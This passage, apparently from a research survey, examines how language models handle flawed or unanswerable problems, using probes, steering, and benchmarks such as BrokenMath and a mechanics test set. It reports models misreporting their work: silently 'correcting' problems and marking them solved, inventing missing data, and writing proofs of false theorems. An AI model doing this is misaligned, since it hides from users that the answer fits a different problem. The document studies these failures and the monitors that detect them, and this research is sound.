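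The threshold can also move without any change in the prompt. Dong and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the hidden states of several models to make them more likely to call a tool. Mistral-24B then called the tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, but its accuracy fell by about three points, so it had not become better at deciding when to call the tool.

The number of false alarms models raise when asked to find problems depends heavily on the model. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), models looked for defects in 15 correct database queries. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 called 47% of them defective and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, while o3-mini raised no false alarms. Fifteen queries are too few to rank the models, but o3-mini's result shows that asking about defects does not always produce false alarms.

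### The effect of a yes-or-no question

A plain question about the premise had nearly the opposite effect to Wagner's check instruction. Wagner asked five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, "Does the following question rest on a false or mistaken premise?" and recorded the probability each gave to "no". Qwen2.5-7B gave "no" an average probability of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with false premises. It therefore called most premises sound, although under the check instruction it had contested more than three-quarters of both the sound questions and those with false premises.

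On CREPE, smaller relatives of the model that scored 95.0% on FaultyScience leaned towards "no". This complicates the second view, because the direct question in FaultyScience, where "yes" meant flawed, might be expected to push models towards "yes". The two tests differ too much for this to prove that the 95.0% was free of bias, but nobody can assume the direction of the bias without testing sound questions.

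A model's answer may also reflect a preference for the word "yes" or "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", whatever the question. Dong and colleagues separated this preference from the threshold for acting by asking each question in two forms, one in which "yes" meant that the model should act and one in which "no" did. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, an apparently strong reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no".

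The probabilities still contain some information, even when nearly every answer is "no". Wagner ranked the questions by the probability that each model gave to a false premise, and this ranking had an AUROC of 0.65 for Llama. If the two bell curves have the same width, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.54, close to the 0.47 that Llama achieved under the check instruction. Llama therefore discriminated about equally well under the two prompts but made very different numbers of objections, as the second view predicts. Qwen2.5-7B fits this view less well. Its ranking corresponds to a d′ of about 0.51, but even this weak ability disappeared under the check instruction.

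### What the hidden states contain

Wagner also trained two probes to predict whether a CREPE question had a false premise. Both used the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. One was a standard classifier. The other averaged the hidden states for questions with and without a false premise, then scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. The table compares the AUROC of both probes with that of the direct question and that of a classifier that used only the words of the question.

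| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct yes/no question | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Words alone | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Trained classifier | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Difference of averages | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Both probes beat the direct question on every model. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless by comparison, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58 even with a classifier trained on it. The models were about as confident when answering questions with false premises as sound ones.

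These scores are far below the 0.97 to 0.99 that the same kind of probe reached on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions on which a classifier using only the words scored 0.87. Much of the difference comes from how that dataset was built. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 1,032 unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and took 2,337 answerable ones from three existing sets of factual questions. They chose answerable questions that were similar in meaning to the unanswerable ones. But many of the unanswerable questions concern personal taste, philosophy or the distant future, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, so a classifier could still learn to tell the two groups apart by genre.

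Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) make a related criticism in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. SelfAware labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable, whatever the model knows about mountains. They conclude that the task tests reading comprehension rather than a model's awareness of its own knowledge. That objection matters less here, because a flaw is also a property of the problem, not the model. The shortcut matters more, because a probe that recognises philosophical questions would not help detect a problem about an impossible beam.

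The probes did partly transfer to new sets of questions. Wagner trained a probe on SelfAware alone and applied it to CREPE, where it scored between 0.65 and 0.70. In a further test on Gemma 2 2B, the SelfAware probe scored 0.76 at separating factual questions about invented countries from similar questions about real ones. Hidden states therefore seem to contain a general signal that something is wrong with a question, but the signal is only moderate on realistic questions.

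### Using a probe to decide when to ask

If a check instruction mainly lowers the model's threshold for objecting, one remedy is to give it only when there is independent reason to suspect a flaw. Wagner used the probe to score each question first, then gave the model the check instruction for the 35% that scored as most suspicious and the ordinary prompt for the rest. The probe had not been trained on any of these questions. As a control, Wagner also gave the instruction for a random 35%. The last two columns below follow from the reported rates.

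| Model and use of the instruction | False premises contested | Sound questions contested | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, always | 74% | 57% | 0.47 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random 35% | 26% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chosen by probe | 42% | 14% | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, always | 76% | 78% | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random 35% | 27% | 27% | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chosen by probe | 41% | 16% | 0.77 | 0.61 |

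The probe made the models' objections more often correct. With equal numbers of flawed and sound questions, the share of objections that concerned a false premise rose from about 56% to 75% for Llama and from 49% to 72% for Qwen. However, Llama also objected to fewer of the false premises, leaving 58% of them uncontested.

The benefit looks smaller with CREPE's natural mixture, in which only a quarter of the questions are flawed. Half of Llama's objections would then concern a false premise, up from 30% when it always received the instruction. Llama would be right about whether to object 75% of the time, no better than if it never objected. Whether the probe is worth using then depends on how much worse it is to miss a false premise than to object to a sound question.

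The rise in d′ also calls for some caution, because the formula assumes bell curves of equal width. Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that this assumption failed for three models judging facts. If a model's suspicion varies more across flawed questions than across sound ones, a stricter threshold alone raises d′. If the widths differ as much as Cacioli found in models trained to follow instructions, the fall in false alarms from 57% to 14% could account for all of Llama's gain. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is better evidence that the probe helped. It was 0.73 for Llama's trained probe and 0.65 for the direct question, a modest advantage.

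### Knowledge that still goes unused

That advantage can be used to defend the first view. If the hidden states separate flawed questions from sound ones better than the model's own verdict does, the model leaves some of that information unused even when asked about flaws. A low threshold for objecting cannot explain this, because moving the threshold does not change how well the model ranks the questions.

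The reply is weaker than the table suggests, because the probes learned what the annotators counted as a false premise from hundreds of labelled CREPE questions, while the models had only the prompt. The probe trained on SelfAware did not have this advantage, and on four of the five models its score was within 0.03 of the direct question's. On the fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, the model's yes-or-no answers ranked the questions worse than guessing.

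Laubrock reports a much larger difference. One of the models was the base version of Apertus, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Probes on its hidden states perfectly separated true from false statements about which country a city is not in. The model's own answers had a d′ of −0.88, so it tended to rank the false statements as truer than the true ones. The choice of threshold cannot explain a ranking that is worse than chance. But these statements were all negated, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the city and country belong together and then reversing the result. The model may have represented the fact without combining it with the "not", and the probe would have learned that last step from its training labels.

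*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. It tested Minerva-7B on 25 facts, using prompts that each contained a falsehood and ended with the same question and the same request to correct any error. The model went along with the falsehood in 18 of the 25 cases when the prompt took it for granted, in three when the prompt stated it openly as a premise, and in one when a leading question suggested it. Minerva evidently had most of the facts it needed, and the request to correct errors cannot explain the difference because it was identical each time. The way the prompt introduced the falsehood might still have affected the model's threshold for objecting, since an open claim invites more scrutiny than an assumption made in passing.

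## The third view: models notice the flaw and answer a corrected problem

On the third view, when models notice a flaw, they often change the problem until it has an answer, then solve the new version. They fail to report the flaw they recognised, so the user receives an answer to a different problem, sometimes with no sign that it is different.

This view and the first one predict different answers. A model that noticed a flaw and carried on should give numbers that depend on the impossible data, while one that repaired the problem should give numbers that fit some possible version of it. But numbers that fit a possible version do not show that the model noticed the flaw. In the F1 question, a model that overlooked the accuracy figure would give the same answer as one that had rejected it. Evidence for the third view therefore also needs some sign, in the reply or the reasoning trace, that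 the model recognised the flaw.

### Silent repair

The knitting problem in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* provides both kinds of evidence. It gives Mariah's yarn as both a quarter of a skein, which would be 91 yards, and 182 yards. With her grandmother's half skein, the total is 273 yards if the fraction is right and 364 if the yardage is right.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the possibilities of a misprint, a bad translation, and an extra figure added to test which numbers it would use. It then answered 364 without mentioning any of these. The researchers object that the model was "deciding on behalf of the user". Nothing in the problem favours 364 over 273, and a user who had typed 182 by mistake would get a wrong total with no reason to doubt it.

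In another example, a campus starts the year with 10 students and the number doubles at the end of every month. That makes five doublings by the end of May, but the problem also says to calculate the May figure as 10 × 2³, which is only three doublings. OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned a possible "mix-up" in its reasoning, then used the formula instead of the monthly rule it was supposed to follow from, and answered that 70 students had joined. Five doublings would give 310.

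The researchers chose these examples to illustrate a pattern and did not count how often it occurred. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) separated silent repairs from other replies. They turned 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into false statements and asked ten models to prove them. In one problem, the original task was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered task was to prove that it has none. They classed a reply as "corrected" if it recovered the original theorem but did not disprove the false one.

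Corrected replies were very uncommon in every model except Grok-4-Fast. Models usually failed by claiming to prove the false statement, which GPT-5 did for 29% of the problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70%. Silent repair cannot explain those failures. It may be rarer here than in word problems because a request to prove a specific statement gives a model less freedom to change the problem than a story with an unneeded number does.

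Silent repairs became more common when Petrov and colleagues told the models to validate each problem before attempting it. False proofs from DeepSeek-V3.1 fell by about 34 percentage points. Across the models, most of the improvement came from replies that corrected the problem, often without telling users that the original statement was false. Scoring every reply without a false proof as a success would hide this omission. Some of the corrections may have come from models that remembered the original theorem and restored it without finding the flaw, though the researchers used recent problems to make that less likely.

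### Wrong answers that mention the problem

Disclosed repair seems to be much more common, at least in simple mathematics. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested five models on 2,600 unanswerable word problems, including one about rows that each contain −6 crayons. The models had to put their final answer in a box, and a reply succeeded only if the box contained a clear statement that the problem had no answer. A boxed number was therefore a failure, regardless of the rest of the reply.

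The researchers then estimated how many of the failed replies mentioned the problem's flaw. The last two columns below are calculated from their rates and show percentages of all the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Rejected in the box | Not rejected, defect mentioned | Not rejected, defect not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 40 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 36 | 23 |
| Phi-4 | 45 | 23 | 32 |
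| Mistral 7B | 40 | 28 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 18 | 44 | 38 |

Claude failed on 58% of the problems when only its boxed answers were counted, but if the estimates are right, it failed to mention the defect anywhere in its reply on only 18%. DeepSeek's boxed answers scored by far the lowest, but it mentioned a defect somewhere in 62% of its replies, almost as often as Phi-4, whose boxed answers scored the highest.

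The estimates are rough because they come from a simple classifier that used only the words in a reply, was trained on part of a set of 100 hand-labelled replies, and was right 75% of the time. Lachenmaier and colleagues applied it only to unanswerable problems, so the results do not show how often the models voiced similar doubts about sound ones. A model can also express a doubt and then use the faulty data anyway, so mentioning a flaw does not show that the model corrected it.

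### Thirty impossible problems in mechanics

The strongest evidence for the third view comes from the first of the two studies by Yang and Wang, which checked what each reply said about the flaw and which problem its numbers answered. The 30 pairs of problems come from five families, with six pairs in each:

- a beam on three supports, with a load greater than the one that makes it collapse;
- a beam on a bed that can push but not pull, with a gauge reading that contradicts the mechanics;
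- a curved strip that is supposed to snap through under a force but is too shallow to do so;
- a turbine disk spinning faster than the speed at which it bursts;
- a disk fitted tightly onto a shaft, which supposedly stays tight after a test that in fact loosens it.

The two methods that checked each problem had to agree on every numerical answer to within one part in a million. A third program, OpenSees, confirmed the flaws in the first three families.

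The researchers gave the problems to 14 models without a warning that any might be flawed. Each reply had to end with a short structured record containing the requested numbers and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The record also had a field for a reason, required only if the status was "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if it gave the status "cannot solve" or left out a required answer.

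The beam on the push-only bed shows the range of outcomes. It is 7.8 metres long and carries a load of 130 kilonewtons near the middle and another of 510 kilonewtons towards the right. The heavier load presses the right side into the bed and lifts the leftmost 2.15 metres off it. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the left end moving down instead of up.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra predicted a rise of 3.49 mm, noted that the gauge reading contradicted this prediction, and chose "cannot solve". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also wrote that the gauge reading was "inconsistent" with the behaviour of the bed, but it then disregarded the reading, gave the correct solution for a beam that lifts off, and marked the problem "solved".

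Two older Anthropic models accepted the gauge reading. Sonnet 5 wrote that the reading "directly confirms the left end remains in contact" and calculated the forces for a beam that touches the bed along its whole length. Haiku 4.5 took the reading as the displacement of the left end and based its answer on that. Both replies had the status "solved", as did Fable's, although only Fable had noticed the contradiction.

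### The 12 missed rejections

Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 rejected 78 of the 90 flawed problems they were given. In the other 12 replies, the models stated the flaw but still reported the problem as solved. In 11 of those, they had answered a corrected problem.

Eight of the 11 repairs set aside the gauge reading, as Fable's did. In another, Fable gave a pressure of zero for the supposedly tight disk, which would be correct for a loose one. The last two were Opus 5's answers to the overloaded beam problems, which ask for the bending moment that remains at the middle support after the load is removed. Opus 5 calculated it for the largest load the beam could carry and explained that it had done so.

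The twelfth reply was also from Opus 5 and also about an overloaded beam, but its numbers did not fit any possible version of the problem because they mixed two different loads. It started from the bending moments at collapse, then subtracted the effect of removing the larger, impossible load, and got 126 kilonewton-metres.

These models therefore recognised all 90 flaws, since all 78 of their rejections also named the planted flaw. Their scores depend on what the grader counts. Opus 5 gets 23 out of 30 if only rejections count, a rule similar to FaultyScience's, and 30 out of 30 if stating the flaw is enough, a rule similar to PCBench's.

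The pattern of misses also fits the third view. All 12 came from the three families in which the researchers' numerical checks allow a corrected version, obtained by ignoring the gauge, using the collapse load, or treating the disk as loose. In the other two families, the shallow strip and the bursting disk, the checks found no possible version of the state the problem asks about, and the three models rejected all 36 of those problems. The families also differ in other ways, so the pattern supports the third view but does not prove it.

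Two AI models, GPT-6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, classified the replies without being told which model had written them, and GPT-6-Astra settled their disagreements. All three were also among the models tested, and no human expert checked the labels. The classification of repairs is still fairly reliable, because comparing the numbers with the known solutions gave the same result for all 12 replies. However, only the AI models judged whether a reply stated the flaw.

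A more serious limit is the narrow range of problems. Eight of the 12 misses come from the beam with the gauge, and six of those come from two beams that all three models repaired. Discarding one odd measurement is an unusually easy repair. The result shows that these models can notice a flaw and still report the problem as solved, but it is a poor guide to how often they would do so on other problems.

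### Misses that were not repairs

Older models failed in other ways. The table shows counts out of 30 problems for eight of the 14 models. The last column includes replies with no usable answer.

| Model | Sound problems solved | Flawed problems rejected | Flaw stated, corrected problem answered | Flaw stated, numbers fit no corrected problem | Neither rejected nor stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
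| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 26 |

Haiku 4.5 neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it in 21 problems. In 14 problems, Sonnet 5 did the calculation that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as with the gauge. Neither failure fits the third view, because a model cannot correct a flaw it has not recognised.

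Opus 4.8's behaviour is closer to the first view. It stated the flaw in eight of its 23 misses, but in five of those eight it neither rejected nor repaired the problem, and returned numbers for a state it had just described as impossible, such as a beam loaded past collapse.

Across all 14 models, those that solved more of the sound problems tended to reject more of the flawed ones, but being able to solve a problem did not guarantee that a model would reject its flawed version. GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the sound problems than Opus 4.8 yet rejected four times as many flawed ones.

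Even the strongest models overlooked flaws in easier problems. Yang and Wang also used 20 pairs of standard textbook problems, each on a single topic. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 23 of the 60 flaws and stated only 11 of those 23. In 25 of their 43 misses on the textbook set, the seven models that were best at solving the harder problems showed no sign of having examined the flaw.

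These models had solved nearly all of a separate set of sound textbook problems, so they could do the mechanics. One possible explanation is that a hard problem forces a model to work out the state of the beam or disk, which reveals the contradiction, while a familiar one lets it apply a formula without checking. But the flaws also differ between the two sets, so the comparison cannot show whether this is the reason. The third view describes only some of the misses, even for the models that fit it best.

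### Replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed"

If a model notices a flaw but has no convenient place to report it, providing one should help. The status "cannot solve" fits poorly when the model has correctly solved a similar problem. It can also mean that the problem is too hard, as it did every time gpt-oss-120b chose it.

Yang and Wang tested this by replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed". A model that chose "flawed" had to name a type of defect from a list, such as missing or contradictory data, and give a reason in one sentence. The prompt still did not tell the models to check anything. Four Anthropic models received both versions of the prompt over the same period. In the table, the arrows run from the "cannot solve" result to the "flawed" result. A joint success means solving the sound problem in a pair and rejecting the flawed one.

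| Model | Pairs | Flawed problems rejected | Sound problems solved | Joint successes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 | 0 → 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 | 1 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 | 0 → 2 |

Sonnet 5 has only 16 pairs because the researchers reached a usage limit. Six of its 16 replies to flawed problems under the original format never arrived, and these count as failures to reject.

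The new field greatly increased rejections, but three of the models solved fewer sound problems with it. False alarms explain only part of that drop. Sonnet 5.5 raised none with the new field and still solved four fewer sound problems, so it must have answered more of them wrongly, though a difference of four in a single run could be partly chance. Sonnet 5.5 also had little to gain from the field, and its joint successes fell by one.

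The result for Opus 5 fits the third view well. In the earlier run, it stated the flaw in every problem it failed to reject, so it may only have lacked a status that matched what it had found. With the status field, it rejected every flawed problem and solved every sound one. If the field had only made it more suspicious of all problems, as the second view predicts, it would probably have rejected some sound ones too.

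Better reporting cannot explain the whole effect. Opus 4.8 also went from 9 rejections to 30, although in the earlier run it did not mention the flaw in 15 of its 23 misses. Sonnet 5 rejected 15 of 16 problems with the new field, although it had stated the flaw in only two of its 27 earlier misses. The new field probably prompted these models to look for flaws, because a model given a list of possible defects can infer that the problem may have one, much as it could from an explicit warning.

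The experiment changed the status, the list of defects and the request for a reason together. To separate reporting from checking, the researchers would have needed to change only the phrase "cannot solve" to "flawed" and see whether models that had missed the flaw still missed it. They also did not classify the new replies, which might have shown whether the models did more checking.

### An explicit warning

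An earlier test combined the new field with an instruction that listed the kinds of flaw to check for and told the model not to solve a flawed problem. Every model that had missed any of the test's nine flaws without the instruction rejected more of them with it. Opus 5 went from three to nine, Opus 4.8 from one to nine, and Sonnet 5 from none to eight.

Five of the 14 models also raised more false alarms, though never more than three in nine. For two of them, the warning reduced the number of joint successes. GPT-5.5, which had already rejected all nine flawed problems, fell from seven to four, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from seven to six.

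Five Anthropic models then received the two parts of the warning, the check instruction and the new field, separately. They had rejected 18 of 45 flawed problems with neither part and 44 with both. Each part alone led to 43 rejections and no false alarms, which again suggests that the field worked much like a warning. However, the tests of the separate parts ran about a day and a half after the other two conditions, and one model's results varied a great deal over such a period.

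### A retest with a different result

That model was Opus 5, which rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three runs of the original prompt. In the new run used as the baseline for the format test, it rejected only 12, although the prompt and the model's identifier had not changed. It still solved 28 of the sound problems. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had altered the model behind the identifier or whether its behaviour varied more than the first three runs suggested.

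The low baseline makes the new field look more effective for Opus 5. Measured against the earlier runs, the gain would have been between one and seven rejections instead of 18. In the retest, Opus 5 failed to reject 18 problems, more than all three models combined in the first round. Nobody has classified those replies, which leaves a gap in the evidence for the third view. The replies may contain more disclosed repairs, or Opus 5 may have stopped noticing the flaws.

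The retest also weakened a comparison between old and new models. On the 21 pairs set aside for this comparison, Opus 5 had at first rejected 15 flawed problems that Opus 4.8 had not, and Opus 4.8 had rejected one that Opus 5 had not. In the retest, those counts fell to two and zero. Sonnet 5.5 kept its lead over Sonnet 5, but only 10 of the 21 pairs were available to test it. One run of a commercial model is therefore weak evidence of how often it rejects flawed problems, even when its ability to solve sound ones is stable.

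### Who reads the answer

Correcting a flawed problem and saying so may be the best response for someone who reads the whole reply. An engineer who reads Fable's answer learns that the gauge reading is inconsistent and also gets the correct forces for a beam that lifts off. If the model only rejected the problem, the engineer would have to ask again. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) found that models can correct a premise and still help with the task. When asked about images, some models pointed out that the animal in a picture was a dog, not a cat, and then answered the user's question about it.

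The main objection is that a model repairing a problem must guess which piece of data is wrong. Fable trusted the stated loads and bed and discarded the gauge reading. On a real site, that reading might be the only measurement, and it could mean that the loads were wrong or that the bed did not behave as assumed. In that case, the forces calculated for a beam that lifts off would be precise but misleading. Disclosing the repair reduces this risk because the engineer can see which figure the model ignored.

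Disclosure also has to be clear enough to notice. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two conflicting descriptions of the role they should play. In ordinary replies, the models acknowledged the conflict 22% of the time, mentioned some tension without calling the descriptions incompatible 36% of the time, and said nothing about it 42% of the time. A reader could easily miss a mention of tension. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) similarly distinguishes telling users that a statement is false from using softer wording, such as calling it "possibly an oversimplification".

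Software that reads only the status would have missed these disclosures and recorded all 12 missed problems as solved, with numerical answers. In six of the 11 repairs, the reason field of the structured record mentioned the change, although the format did not require a reason for a solved problem. In the other five, the explanation appeared only in the prose, so a program that saved only the record would have lost it.

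AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other programs (tools), often write no prose at all. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested them on conflicts between a user's stored preferences and the instructions for a task. In 887 of 1,383 runs, the model settled the conflict by calling a tool, and in 876 of those it wrote nothing with the call. Across all runs, the models mentioned the conflict in 5.1% and stopped to ask about it in 5.9%.

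A task's instructions can also discourage disclosure. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examined requests containing a false claim and found that instructions to stick to the task, such as "no additional commentary needed", suppressed corrections the most. Someone who asks for only a number so that the output is easy to process may therefore be removing the warning that the number answers a different problem.

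Yang and Wang recommend a status for reporting a flaw, a request to check the problem, or a separate checking program that can refuse an answer. In their own formats, a model could report the problem as either solved or flawed, but not as solved after a correction. Adding a status for corrected problems, with a required field for the change, would let software distinguish these solutions from ordinary ones without losing the answer.

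## Is the flaw recognised while the model is solving?

The first view depends on evidence that models recognise flaws while solving, when the prompt doesn't ask about them. Some replies provide direct evidence. In Yang and Wang's mechanics tests, for example, some replies stated the flaw but still reported the problem as solved. For replies that never mention the flaw, researchers have examined the models' hidden states and stopped their reasoning partway through.

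### Questions that a passage cannot answer

Early evidence came from reading comprehension. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models passages, each with a question about it. Many passages did not contain the answer, so these items resemble problems with missing data. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer, and a second version hinted that the question might be unanswerable.

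The researchers also trained probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer of hidden states as the model generated the first token of its answer. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for detecting unanswerable questions with Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model. When replies are scored, the model is counted as detecting an unanswerable question if it declines to answer. The last column follows from the make-up of each test set.

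| Test set | Replies, no hint | Replies, hint | Probe, no hint | Probe, hint | Calling every question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 57.4 |

Without the hint, Flan-T5 rarely declined to answer, but the probe did as well as it did with the hint. With the hint, the model's replies identified unanswerable questions about as well as the probe did. This is what we would expect on the first view, in which the model already had the information and the hint led it to use it. The Natural Questions result is weaker than it looks, because a probe that called every question unanswerable would have scored nearly as well. The hint also lowered F1 scores for the answers to answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the models and test sets.

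Slobodkin and colleagues then tested whether a model uses this information. They altered the hidden states of another model, Flan-UL2, just enough that no linear probe could recover whether a question was answerable. The F1 score of its replies on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The erased information had therefore contributed to the refusals Flan-UL2 did make. The experiment does not explain why the model answered the other unanswerable questions.

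In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones to get a direction in the space of hidden states. They then added multiples of this direction to the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B as the models ran, a technique called *steering*. At the strongest setting, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. With the direction reversed, they declined 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones.

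The direction clearly affects whether these models decline to answer, but adding enough of it made them decline almost everything, which looks more like a lower threshold for declining than better judgement. Some effect was also likely because Lavi and colleagues tried many candidate directions and kept the one that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable". Every prompt also told the models that they could give that answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary solve prompts.

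### Interrupting a reasoning model

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on SUM, a set of maths problems with added defects such as deleted or vague information or unrealistic conditions. The models were told not to make extra assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information or was unsolvable. A model that recognised a flaw therefore had an easy way to report it.

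In some replies, the model correctly abstained. In others, it invented the missing information. For example, one answer about buying an appliance added a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. In the rest, the model was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit. One of these traces was for an expression with an undefined operation, ⊗. It contained a statement that the problem might lack information, then a question about whether the operation was associative, but no conclusion.

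Running out of tokens is a different failure from answering without mentioning the flaw, because the user receives no answer. It was also the most common failure. On the test set, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 16.9% of the unanswerable problems, invented an answer to 27.8% and ran out of tokens on 55.3%.

Liu and colleagues went back to the failed traces and stopped the models wherever they wrote "wait" in the endless traces, and at paragraph breaks in the traces that led to invented answers. At each point, they made the model give a final answer immediately and, separately, asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable. The models correctly answered "I don't know" at a stopping point in more than half of the endless traces and in a notable share of those with invented answers. They also gave correct explanations for a high proportion of both kinds.

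Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the flaws and failed to act on them. However, a model that says "I don't know" halfway through a calculation may not have finished it. They acknowledge that a model might also give this reply at random, which is why they asked for explanations. But asking why a question is unanswerable tells the model that there is a flaw, whereas the direct question in FaultyScience allowed the answer "no". A correct explanation shows that the model could find the flaw at that point once told that it existed, but the model may not have noticed it earlier.

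Liu and colleagues do not report interrupting traces on sound problems, which would show how often models say "I don't know" when there is no flaw. In another experiment, they used an interim "I don't know" to trigger a warning, and accuracy on sound problems fell in all five models, by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points. Presumably some sound problems also produced an interim "I don't know" and triggered the warning.

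### Reading the trace as it unfolds

The probes avoid the problem of leading questions. Liu and colleagues trained them on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, using hidden states from throughout each trace. At each stage, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning continued and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. For complete traces, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 on SUM and between 0.87 and 0.97 on UMWP, a set of simpler word problems that were not in the training data.

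The rise could mean that the models gradually worked out what was wrong, or it could come from the text of the traces. Once a model has written that information is missing, its hidden states will reflect that sentence, and the probe may be detecting little else. The model would still have recognised the flaw, but the trace alone would have shown this. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the trace would separate the two explanations. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) made a similar comparison for mistakes in reasoning. Across nine models, predictions from hidden states had an AUROC about 0.20 higher than predictions from the text, so hidden states can contain information that a model has not written down.

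Liu and colleagues also measured how confident the models were when they said "I don't know" at the stopping points. In the traces that failed, the models gave this answer less often and with lower confidence than in those that ended in correct abstention. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models recognised the flaws but lacked the confidence to act. But recognition itself may have been weaker in the failures. A model that abstains only when the evidence of a flaw passes a fixed threshold would then continue in those cases, without ignoring anything it had clearly recognised.

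### A warning triggered by a probe

The same probes can be used to decide when to warn a model. Liu and colleagues checked the probe after each segment of reasoning. If its estimate that the problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, they inserted an instruction that forbade unstated assumptions and said, "There are signs that this question may lack sufficient information". The instruction also told the model to stop and say "I don't know" if any step depended on something missing. They also made the model finish early.

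The table shows percentages for the SUM test set, which has 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems. The arrows run from the unmodified model to the model with the monitor and warning.

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion | Answerable problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 27.8 → 15.7 | 55.3 → 23.4 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 25.0 → 14.8 | 53.9 → 11.3 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
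| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 → 74.3 | 25.0 → 15.9 | 38.0 → 9.9 | 70.4 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 16.6 → 12.4 | 36.3 → 12.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 17.9 → 9.5 | 27.8 → 12.3 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

Abstention rose sharply, while the share of answerable problems that the models solved fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. The models also gave correct reasons for most of the extra abstentions. According to an AI grader, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave a correct reason for abstaining on 53.2% of the unanswerable problems, up from 14.4%.

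Much of the improvement came from the warning. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 43.3% of the unanswerable problems when the method only added the warning, and on 26.1% when it only made the model finish early. Liu and colleagues do not report results for adding the warning to every problem or to a random selection, so the probe's contribution is hard to isolate.

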